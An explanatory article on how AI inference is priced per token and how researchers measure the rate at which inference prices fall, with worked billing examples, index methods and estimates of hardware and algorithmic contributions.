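# AI inference prices and the pace of AI deployment

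## How AI inference is sold and what a call costs

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, while training is the earlier process that sets the model's parameters. Every question to a chatbot and every step of a coding agent requires inference, which uses chip time that someone pays for. Sellers measure this work in tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) and quote prices in dollars per million tokens. In November 2026, a million input tokens cost $0.10 on the cheapest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and $8 on the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

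The amount of text in a token varies, because each developer splits text in its own way and can change its method. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it kept the previous model's regular price per token but introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits the text. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, a running log of model prices, put the same documents through both versions. The new one produced 42% more tokens for English text, 27% more for Python code and about the same number for Chinese. At the regular price, the same English text therefore cost roughly two fifths more, an increase that did not appear in price lists.

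### Four kinds of token

AI providers charge different prices for four kinds of token. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences to the computing each kind needs. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including the question, any attached documents and the earlier turns of the conversation. The chips can process all of them in a single pass, so they are fairly cheap. Output tokens cost more because the model generates them one at a time, with another pass for each. Across the models that Demirer and colleagues tracked, the median output price was three times the input price, and the ratio was higher for more capable models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model on public sale, the ratio is five.

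Sellers offer cached input because applications often send the same text repeatedly. A coding agent, for example, sends the same instructions and files on every call, with a little new material at the end. The seller can store its intermediate results for the repeated opening and reload them, which skips most of the computation. OpenAI charges 5% of the normal input rate for these tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra. Writing tokens to the cache costs more than ordinary input. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists ordinary input at $8 per million tokens, a cache write that lasts 30 minutes at $10, and one that lasts 12 hours at $20.

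Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Demirer and colleagues rank them as the most expensive kind to serve, since they need computing and memory beyond ordinary generation. OpenAI's price list has no separate rate for them. They are billed as output, so they raise the price of a call by adding tokens, and a two-line answer can require thousands of billed tokens. Customers can turn the amount of reasoning up or down.

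### One bill, worked through

Suppose a coding agent makes one call to GPT-6.2 Astra at the standard rates of November 2026. It sends 200,000 tokens, of which 160,000 repeat material from an earlier call, and gets back 10,000 tokens, including reasoning.

| | Tokens | Rate per million | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 40,000 | $8.00 | $0.32 | $0.32 |
| Repeated input | 160,000 | $0.40 cached, $8.00 uncached | $0.064 | $1.28 |
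| Output | 10,000 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Total | 210,000 | | $0.784 | $2.00 |

Caching takes about 61% off the bill. With caching, the output makes up under 5% of the tokens and half of the cost.

The table leaves out the cost of filling the cache. The first call in the series writes those 160,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs $1.60 instead of the $1.28 for plain input and brings the call's total to $2.32. If nine more calls follow within the half hour, all ten cost $9.38, against $20 with no caching. The 30-minute write recovers its extra cost the first time the agent reuses the material, and the 12-hour write does so after two reuses.

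The price of a call also depends on its speed and the length of its prompt. OpenAI sells a tier at half the standard rates, where the same call costs $0.39, and an Ultrafast tier at three times the standard rates, where it costs $2.35. Ultrafast rises to six times the standard rates in March 2027. For the previous flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so an agent's input tokens can double in price as its history accumulates.

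### Who sells it

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models. Hosting firms run models on large clusters of chips and sell access to the models. The big hosts are the cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud), but there are also specialists such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq. Marketplaces connect customers to hosts. The largest, OpenRouter, gives a software developer one connection to hundreds of models, passes on the hosts' own prices, and charges a 5.5% fee when the customer buys credits. Some firms fill several of these roles. Google, for example, trains, hosts and sells its Gemini models.

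The number of hosts competing to sell a model depends on who holds its parameters. Only the developer and its chosen partners can run a closed model, and they nearly always charge the same. On November 18, 2026, ModelIndex's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed the model at $8, $40 and $0.40 from each of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The exception is a 10% surcharge for processing that stays within a region. Amazon also applied this surcharge to the earlier model, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* listing.

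Any firm with enough chips can download an open-weight model's parameters and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, and most of the new hosts served open-weight models. Fourteen open-weight models had ten or more hosts. Prices for the same open-weight model vary a good deal between hosts, and these models cost around 90% less than closed models with similar test scores.

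Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that buyers cannot store or resell inference tokens, because purchase and use happen together, and concludes that there is no secondary market to even out prices. That conclusion is a little too strong, because access can still be resold. Willison describes a trade, mostly in China, in which resellers pool access keys obtained through free trials, unprotected support bots or stolen cards and sell discounted access through a relay.

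### Metered access, subscriptions and contracts

Software developers mostly buy metered access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and pay posted rates per token. In August 2026, Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, or $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let Meta use their data to improve its products.

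Individuals usually pay a flat monthly fee, from $20 up to several hundred dollars, for a plan with a usage limit instead of metered billing. Heavy users pay far less this way than they would at metered rates. Willison estimated in June 2026 that a month of his personal use would cost about $1,000 at metered rates from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he paid each firm $100. The metered price may differ from what it cost the firms to serve that usage. Agents are straining these plans because they run for hours on a single instruction. GitHub used to charge for its Copilot coding assistant by the request, regardless of how much each request consumed, but in April 2026 it moved to limits based on tokens.

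Large companies negotiate discounts by committing to a volume of spending, and the terms are mostly private. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, an index built from 21,024 posted prices, warns that if such discounts have grown, the prices buyers pay have fallen faster than the public record shows. The details that become public are more about budgets than rates. For example, Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, then capped each employee at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool.

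### Four meanings of "price"

Two people can disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper and both be right, because the word covers at least four quantities.

The *list price* is the posted rate per million tokens before discounts. Most studies start from it because it is public and dated. Developers of closed models rarely change the price of a model already on sale, and they launch each new model at close to the price of the one it replaces.

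The *effective price* is what buyers pay on average per million tokens, after discounts, caching and their choice of model. It can be far below the list price. On the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at a list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, Willison's coding agents used about 58.7 million tokens, 98% of them cache reads, for about $83, or $1.41 per million. The effective price can also change by a different percentage than the list prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same rates as Fable 5, and GPT-6.2 Astra cut the input and output rates by 20% and the cached rate by 60%. Willison's tokens would have cost $43 at the GPT-6.2 Astra rates, 48% less than the $83 at the earlier rates.

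The *fixed-capability price* is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance on a given date. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023. By February 2025, according to Du, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks at $0.10 per million. Few buyers' bills fell 300-fold, because buyers used the savings to switch to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid for input tokens on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025.

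The *price per task* is the cost of all the tokens a model uses to finish a task. It is probably the most important number for a business deciding whether to use AI for a piece of work. Models with identical list prices can have different prices per task. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember both charge $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on shorter prompts. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison reproduces, the two scored almost the same at a high reasoning setting, but Haiku cost $0.25 per task and Ember cost $0.12.

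Sellers also compete on the cost of completing a task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work at 5% of the cost, though the two models have the same input and output rates. The twentyfold gap deserves some suspicion because it comes from the seller and from a single test. For the preceding pair of models, which also had equal list prices, Artificial Analysis spent $13,129 running its benchmark on Anthropic's model, about two and a half times the $5,324 it spent on OpenAI's.

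The price per task can rise while the list price falls. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) gives the costs. At high reasoning effort, the drawing cost 18 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 12 cents on its successor, which has a lower list price. At maximum effort, it cost 63 cents on the old model and 89 cents on the new one, because the new model generated about 22,000 tokens and the old one fewer than 13,000. One drawing per setting is a tiny sample, but any bill is the rate multiplied by the number of tokens, and a developer's price list fixes only the rate.

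### From GPT-3 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Du dates the start of the market to June 2020, when OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to paying customers. The table gives OpenAI's list price for input to its main model of the time.

| Date | Model | Input, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | $60 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $2 |
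| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 |

OpenAI's prices fell by a factor of 34 over five and a half years, then rose with GPT‑6 Astra. It launched at nearly six times the price of GPT-5.2, matching what Anthropic already charged for its best model, as Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026).

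Some of that turn comes from which models the table lists. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 alongside a Pro version priced at $21 for input and $168 for output. The Pro price is arguably the right one for tracking the frontier price, meaning the price of the most capable model on sale, and on that basis GPT-6 Astra was a price cut. The table also does not measure the price of a fixed level of capability, which kept falling while OpenAI's top rate rose.

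### What a forecaster has to settle

People who expect inference to keep getting cheaper usually point to some mix of three forces. Better chips and software lower the cost of serving each token, some sellers accept thin margins or losses to win customers, and open-weight models give buyers an alternative when a closed model costs too much. But engineers could run short of easy savings, investors could start asking for profits, and the developers of open-weight models could fall behind or stop releasing their parameters. If only a few firms could then supply the best models, those firms would have more control over their prices.

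Inference prices matter to more than the sellers because they may help determine how quickly AI spreads, and so how much time people have to test and monitor it. Many economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that finds uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. In the 2026 version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis compare the market for inference with earlier technologies of this kind. Those technologies also needed redesigned work, training and new equipment before they brought benefits. If the same is true of AI, halving the token price could speed its spread by less than the size of the cut suggests.

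## Measuring how fast inference prices fall

Published estimates of how fast inference prices fall range from 7% to more than 90% a year, even for overlapping periods. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in method. New models arrive every month, so researchers have to decide what to hold fixed when they compare prices over time, and they have done this in four main ways.

### Four methods, three models

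Two models, Small and Large, are on sale on two dates a year apart, and a third, New, goes on sale on the second date. The table gives each model's capability score, price per million tokens and share of the tokens buyers use.

| Model | Capability | First price | Second price | First share of tokens | Second share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | $1 | $1 | 80% | 30% |
| Large | 2 | $10 | $9 | 20% | 10% |
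| New | 3 | not on sale | $4 | none | 60% |

A *matched-model index* tracks the price of each model that buyers could get on both dates. Small's price stayed the same and Large's fell by a tenth, so the ratios of later price to earlier price are 1.0 and 0.9. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.949, so the index falls 5%. The index leaves out New because it has no earlier price. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index.

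A *hedonic index* uses all five prices to estimate how much the price of a given level of capability changed. It comes from fitting one equation:

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ × (0 on the first date, 1 on the second)

Here β is the increase in log price per step of capability, and δ is the change in log price between the dates for a model of constant capability. The best fit gives β = 1.015, so each step of capability multiplies the price by about 2.8. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.043 and their average capability rose from 1.5 to 2, so δ = 0.043 − 1.015 × 0.5 = −0.464. Since e^−0.464 is 0.63, the hedonic index falls 37%, even though the average log price rose.

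The *fixed-capability price* for a capability of 2 fell 60%, from $10 to $4, because New outperforms Large and costs less. The price for a capability of 1 didn't fall, and there was no price for a capability of 3 on the first date. Researchers who use this method therefore repeat it at many capability scores and average the results.

The *effective price* was 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $10 = $2.80 per million tokens on the first date. On the second date it was $3.60, 29% more, because many of Small's users had moved to a better model that costs four times as much.

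### Measuring the whole price list

Zhu applied the matched-model and hedonic methods to the posted prices of 3,208 models, most of them recovered from archived web pages. The hedonic method also needs a capability number for each model. No single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can supply it, because none covers every model and the older ones become too easy. Zhu borrowed a technique from educational testing that estimates students' ability and exams' difficulty together:

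logit(score) = a × (capability − d) + error

The logit maps a score between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale. Here d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fitted the equation to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities of 782 models. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from before and after July 2024 serve as anchors that put the older and newer tests on one scale.

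The study uses list prices, blended at three parts input to one part output. In its November 2026 version, the matched-model index fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs) between January 2025 and July 2026, and the hedonic index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs). The 95% interval for the hedonic estimate runs from 10% to 59%.

As in the invented market, the whole fall in the hedonic index came from better models. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. The matched-model index misses most of this fall because sellers seldom reprice a model they already offer.

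The fall also came in steps. Half of it occurred in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Its net change was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so a modest fall or a modest rise would both fit the data. This is weak evidence that the decline has ended, because the data stop just as OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models in late July (财联社, *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩*, 2026).

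Capability is estimated with error, and the measured rate of price decline depends on the treatment of that error. Before seeing any results, Zhu chose to draw 20 plausible capability values for each model and average over them. The draws use no price information, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price, so the resulting figure of 0.51 (a 40% fall a year) is conservative. A standard correction for measurement error gives 0.75 (53%), and taking the capability estimates at face value gives 0.89 (59%).

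### The contamination audit

Benchmark questions often end up online and then in the text that developers use to train models. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises a model's score above its real ability. If newer models were trained on more of the questions than older ones, their capability gains look too large, and hedonic estimates overstate how much prices fell.

Zhu planned to compare models released before each anchor benchmark's publication with models released after it. Seven of the ten anchors came out before nearly every model in the data, so that comparison was possible for only three. A fallback test grouped models by release year and checked whether a benchmark's difficulty depended on the year, after allowing for scores that bunch near the maximum. It worked for nine anchors and flagged six, including MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice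 exam in PhD-level science. The results are consistent with contamination but don't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu then rebuilt the capability scale without the six flagged anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated annual fall in prices shrank to between 29% and 32% (0.34 to 0.38 in logs). Only one of the three new estimates has an interval that excludes zero.

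An index can change this much even when the ranking of models is stable, because it depends on how far apart they are in capability. If New had a capability of 2.1 instead of 3 in the invented market, it would still be the best model, but the hedonic fall would drop from 37% to 29%. In Zhu's data, the distance travelled in capability stayed about the same, but the price attached to each step changed, roughly halving under two of the three treatments of error.

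The hedonic fall is between 29% and 59% a year across all six combinations of error treatment and anchor set. Zhu has no way to rank the combinations, so a forecaster should use the whole range. Each central estimate is at least four times the matched-model figure.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it fell. The token counts came from a single round of measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The three series differ even in direction, with annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and every interval includes zero. The data are too limited to rule out a large fall.

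### The cheapest way to reach a score

The research group Epoch AI has produced the best-known estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls. The earlier estimate, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), used six benchmarks. For example, in its data for matching the original GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, each row is a model that reached that score at a new lowest price.

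| Released | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices and got 40-fold a year. Their estimates for other benchmarks and scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. They warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

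Those figures are prices per token, which became a weaker guide once models began to generate thousands of reasoning tokens before answering. Epoch AI's newer study, by Emberson and Roodman, measures the cost of answering a benchmark question, using the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each score and date. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter over roughly three years, or about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

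Roodman and Bye's main example starts with OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. (The release date they give, January 31, 2025, is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Their average rate of 13-fold a year would give only a 47-fold drop in 18 months. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price by 80% after launch, which would account for a factor of five if the $0.0004 includes that cut. GPQA Diamond is also one of the anchors that Zhu flagged. If Luna's training data included some of the questions, its score overstates how cheaply it could answer new ones.

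### Why new capabilities get cheaper fastest

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when the score is first reached, a pace of 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The decline also slowed in Cottier's GPT-4 example, where the price fell 75-fold in the first year, then barely moved between May and December 2024.

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a capability level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Early prices are probably also high because the first model to reach a score is usually an expensive flagship running at a high reasoning setting, which can do much more than the test requires. Smaller models that do just enough come later. The lowest price also falls as more models qualify. In Zhu's data, about 14 models were above the median capability in January 2025, and about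 268 were above that same level by July 2026. The cheapest of 268 models will tend to cost less than the cheapest of 14, even if no seller changes a price.

Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the age of a capability. A firm that could automate a job if the cost fell tenfold would wait about 11 months at the average rate of 13-fold a year. It would wait about six months at the early rate, which applies to a capability that a model reached only last month, and 18 months at the later rate, which applies to one that is two years old. The six-month estimate is a little optimistic, because the pace slows during the wait. If the quarterly rate declines evenly in logs between Roodman and Bye's two figures, the cost of a new capability falls about 37-fold in its first year and 9-fold in its second.

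### What buyers pay

Two indexes track the effective price. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* is a daily average price across sellers of frontier and open-weight models, weighted by volume. In October 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Ramp's figure was down 48% from a late-February peak of $1.22, which puts it at about 63 cents. Silicon Data's was down 54% from a late-May peak of $2.07, to about 95 cents.

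An effective price can fall because sellers cut their rates, buyers cache more of their input, or buyers switch to cheaper models. To see how these causes combine, suppose a buyer's model costs $10 per million tokens for fresh input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At first, 35% of the buyer's tokens are fresh input, 60% are cached input and 5% are output.

| Change | Average price per million tokens | Fall from the row above |
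|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6.60 | |
| The seller cuts every rate by 20% | $5.28 | 20% |
| Cached input rises to 85% of tokens and fresh input drops to 10% | $3.48 | 34% |
| The buyer moves half its tokens to a model at a fifth of the price | $2.09 | 40% |

The total fall is 68%, and the price cut accounts for only about a fifth of it, measured in logs. A buyer who changes nothing benefits from just that fifth. Caching makes the same work cheaper, while trading down means buying a cheaper product that may not do the job as well.

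Extra caching can lower the average price per token while raising the bill. Suppose the buyer in the first row spends $6.60 on a job that takes a million tokens, then switches to an agent that rereads its files and adds another million cached tokens. The job now costs $7.60, so the bill has risen 15%, while the average price has fallen 42%, to $3.80 per million tokens.

Public figures don't separate the effects of price cuts, switching to cheaper models and caching on the 2026 fall, but there is evidence for all three. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites the 80% price cut to Luna and price cuts by Anthropic in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) shows frontier models' share of tokens dropping from 53% in August to 45% in September, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Phillips quotes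 an OpenRouter executive who says long agent sessions are lowering the average price because they reuse so much cached input.

Much of the fall came late. Roytburg reports that between August 1 and early September, OpenAI's effective price dropped 38% to 48 cents and Anthropic's dropped 22% to 90 cents, which implies starting prices of about 77 cents and $1.15. Zhu's study period ended just before these drops, which helps explain why the hedonic index was flat through July while the effective price had nearly halved by October.

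Other measures for the first half of 2026 show little or no fall. Prices fell only 6% from January to the end of May, according to data on enterprises and developers from YipitData, a market research firm. The average price per token rose almost 20% in May and held steady in June on a gateway run by the software company Vercel (2026), which developers use to reach many models. New flagship models can temporarily raise an average. Roytburg describes spikes after the launches of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and both spikes faded.

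Silicon Data's head of research told Phillips that the decline partly reflects a shift to open-weight models, but Ramp found that only 3.6% of businesses on its platform used them and doubted that they were driving the trend. Both could be right about their own index, because Silicon Data's includes open-weight models and Ramp's covers only two companies that sell closed models.

The choice of weights can matter more than any of these causes. The Grid's *Grid Intelligence Indices* put the average price on OpenRouter at $5.11 on October 22, 2026, when Silicon Data's index was below a dollar. The Grid uses list prices and weights each model by the money spent on it, so expensive models count for more. Dividing The Grid's figure for daily spending, $32 million, by its figure for daily tokens, 28.1 trillion, gives an average weighted by tokens of $1.14 per million. In the invented market, switching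 from token weights to spending weights raises the average from $3.60 to $5.00.

### Matching the measure to the question

Each measure suits a different kind of forecast.

| Question | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What will it cost to keep using the same model? | Matched-model index | Down 7% a year (Zhu) |
| How much has the price list fallen, allowing for quality? | Hedonic index | Down 40% a year, or 29% to 59% with other methods (Zhu) |
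| When will today's capability become affordable? | Fixed-capability price, per question | Down 13-fold a year, faster at first (Roodman and Bye) |
| What do businesses pay per token? | Effective price | Down 48% from February to October 2026 (Phillips) |

The widest gap is between Zhu's estimate that prices fall 40% a year and Epoch AI's estimate that they fall 13-fold a year, or 92%. Tracking the cheapest model explains little of this gap. Zhu found that the lowest list price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell 37% a year, close to the 40% hedonic estimate. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 57% a year, still far less than 92%.

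The rest probably comes from differences in what the two studies count. Emberson and Roodman measure cost per question, which falls when a model needs fewer tokens as well as when the price per token drops. Their data start in 2023 and include scores that models had only just reached, and prices fall fastest soon after a score is first reached. Zhu's data aren't enough to test this, because they include per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI study.

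Zhu's main index also weights every model listing equally, regardless of usage. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a hedonic index fell by 1.94 in logs without usage weights and 3.07 with them. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the direction is plausible. Buyers tend to move toward models that offer more for the money, so an equally weighted index will understate the price decline they see.

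### Common mistakes

- The most common error is to quote a fixed-capability fall as a fall in bills, although buyers tend to spend the savings on better models or more tokens. In Ramp's data, business spending on tokens held flat for two months even as the price per token fell.

- Indexes of what buyers pay are often quoted from their peak. Ramp's 48% fall in about eight months would be 62% a year if it continued, but it starts from the highest point of the year. The peak can also move. In September Ramp put it at $1.15 in March, and by October the published figure was $1.22 in late February.

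- Logs, percentages and multiples are easy to confuse. A fall of 0.51 in logs is 40%, and a 13-fold fall is 92%. Quarterly falls compound, so four quarters at 47% cannot be added up to 188%.

- A change of data source can look like a change in price. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a fall of 0.73 a year through August 2026. August was the only month with prices taken from live web pages instead of archived ones, and most of the models in the index changed with the source. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero. Zhu withdrew the figure.

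- Short windows give unstable rates. Starting Zhu's series one month later, in February 2025, cuts the annual fall from 0.51 to 0.43, because it leaves out one of the big steps. Zhu cautions against using the rate to forecast later months.

- Joining unlike series creates false trends. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reported that businesses paid $10 per million tokens in early 2024 and $2.50 in March 2025. Setting those figures beside the 2026 index suggests one smooth decline, but Ramp's own averages can differ at a single date. Ramp gave $0.72 as the average for April 2026, with individual models ranging from $0.07 for GPT-5-nano to $2.31 for GPT-4o, only weeks after its index had peaked above a dollar.

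- A falling token price is sometimes taken as proof that computing has become cheaper. In 2026 the two moved apart, according to Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*: token prices fell while the cost of renting AI chips rose.

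## Estimating how much of the fall comes from chips and software

Token prices can fall while chip rents rise because rent is only one term in the cost of a token. For a seller that rents its chips, the cost is:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use)

A chip that rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.83. If customers keep the chip busy only half the time, the seller still pays for the idle half, and the cost doubles to $1.67.

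A rent of $3 an hour is realistic for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that transaction price for mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Using the advertised rate instead of the transaction price raises the estimated cost per token by 29%.

The price of a finished task depends on two more terms:

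price per task = cost per token × tokens per task × markup

Better chips and software lower the cost per token and the number of tokens per task. Competition lowers the markup.

### How each technique changes the cost

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

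The chips' arithmetic speed limits the input stage. Memory speed limits the output stage, because for each new token the chips read from memory the model's weights and stored results for the user's earlier text.

*Batching* means serving many users together so that they share each reading of the weights. The weights are 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds however many users share it. Producing 1,000 tokens for each of B users takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds. Beyond about 869 users, arithmetic becomes the limit and the time is 1.5B milliseconds. The table applies these equations at $3 per chip-hour, or $216 an hour for the rack.

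| Users in the batch | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | $52 |
| 100 | 109,000 | $0.55 |
| 869 | 667,000 | $0.09 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | $0.09 |

The one-user cost is an overestimate, because a rack with few users can skip some of Kimi's weights. Real systems also lose time to communication and imperfect software, so the lowest costs are underestimates. After adding a further speed-up and calibrating the model against 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI estimated the rack's output at about 400,000 tokens a second.

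*Lower-precision arithmetic* stores each weight in fewer bits. The 500-gigabyte figure is based on four bits per weight. At eight bits, the chips would have to read twice as much data, and the output for 100 users would drop from 109,000 tokens a second to about 56,000. Using too few bits makes a model's answers worse.

*Mixture-of-experts models* split their weights into groups and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights per token, which cuts the arithmetic about 31-fold. The memory savings are much smaller because the chips still have to hold every group, and a large batch of requests uses almost all of them.

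*Overlapping the two stages* lets the processors start on new users' input while waiting for memory. At 869 users, this shortens a cycle from 2.17 seconds to 1.30.

*Speculative decoding* uses a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. Each correct guess saves one read of the weights. The best versions triple output speed but don't speed up input processing, so the total gain is 1.6- to 2-fold. The technique stops helping once arithmetic limits speed.

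*Prompt caching* skips the arithmetic for repeated input. By Epoch AI's equations, caching 90% of the input would raise the rack's maximum output 2.5-fold. Reaching that maximum would take about 8,700 simultaneous users, ten times as many as without caching, because with fewer users memory speed would still limit output.

*Better chips* help most when they improve whatever limits the system's output. The next version of the rack has 1.5 times the arithmetic speed and about 1.5 times the memory capacity, but it reads that memory no faster. In this model, it would not increase output for a batch of 100 users, but would increase it 1.5-fold for a large enough batch.

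*Distillation* trains a small model on the output of a larger one, so that it can do similar work with fewer weights. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, which reduces the tokens per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2.

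### Separating technology from competition

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much of the fall in prices comes from better algorithms. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to autumn 2025, always taking the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens that each model used on a benchmark and fitted this regression:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

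The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for a model with a given score. For example, a value of −1.95 means the cost falls sevenfold each year. The logit is the transformation Zhu used for capability scores.

The main regression excludes any model that scored worse and cost more than an earlier one, because a buyer would have no reason to choose it. In this regression, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition. With all models included, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, used only 21 prices and was too uncertain to rule out no progress.

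The researchers then isolated the contribution of algorithms:

1. They repeated the regression with open-weight models alone. Competition between hosts should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them.
2. They divided the yearly fall in open-weight prices by a published estimate of the yearly fall in hardware prices.
3. They attributed the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to algorithms.

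To apply this to the whole decline, suppose hypothetically that the cost of reaching a given score falls sevenfold a year across all models and 4.5-fold among open-weight models, while computing gets 1.5 times cheaper.

| Cause | Yearly factor | Share of the fall, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.0 | 56% |
| Hardware | 1.5 | 21% |
| Shrinking markups and other differences between closed and open-weight models | 1.56 | 23% |
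| Total | 7.0 | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. Among models that scored 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, only closed models had a sudden price drop, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of competition.

The 3-fold figure is less certain than it looks. It averages over a wide spread, since prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimate also excludes price increases, most of which came from cheap hosts dropping old models. This is reasonable for measuring technology but would understate what some buyers paid. A study cited in support found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

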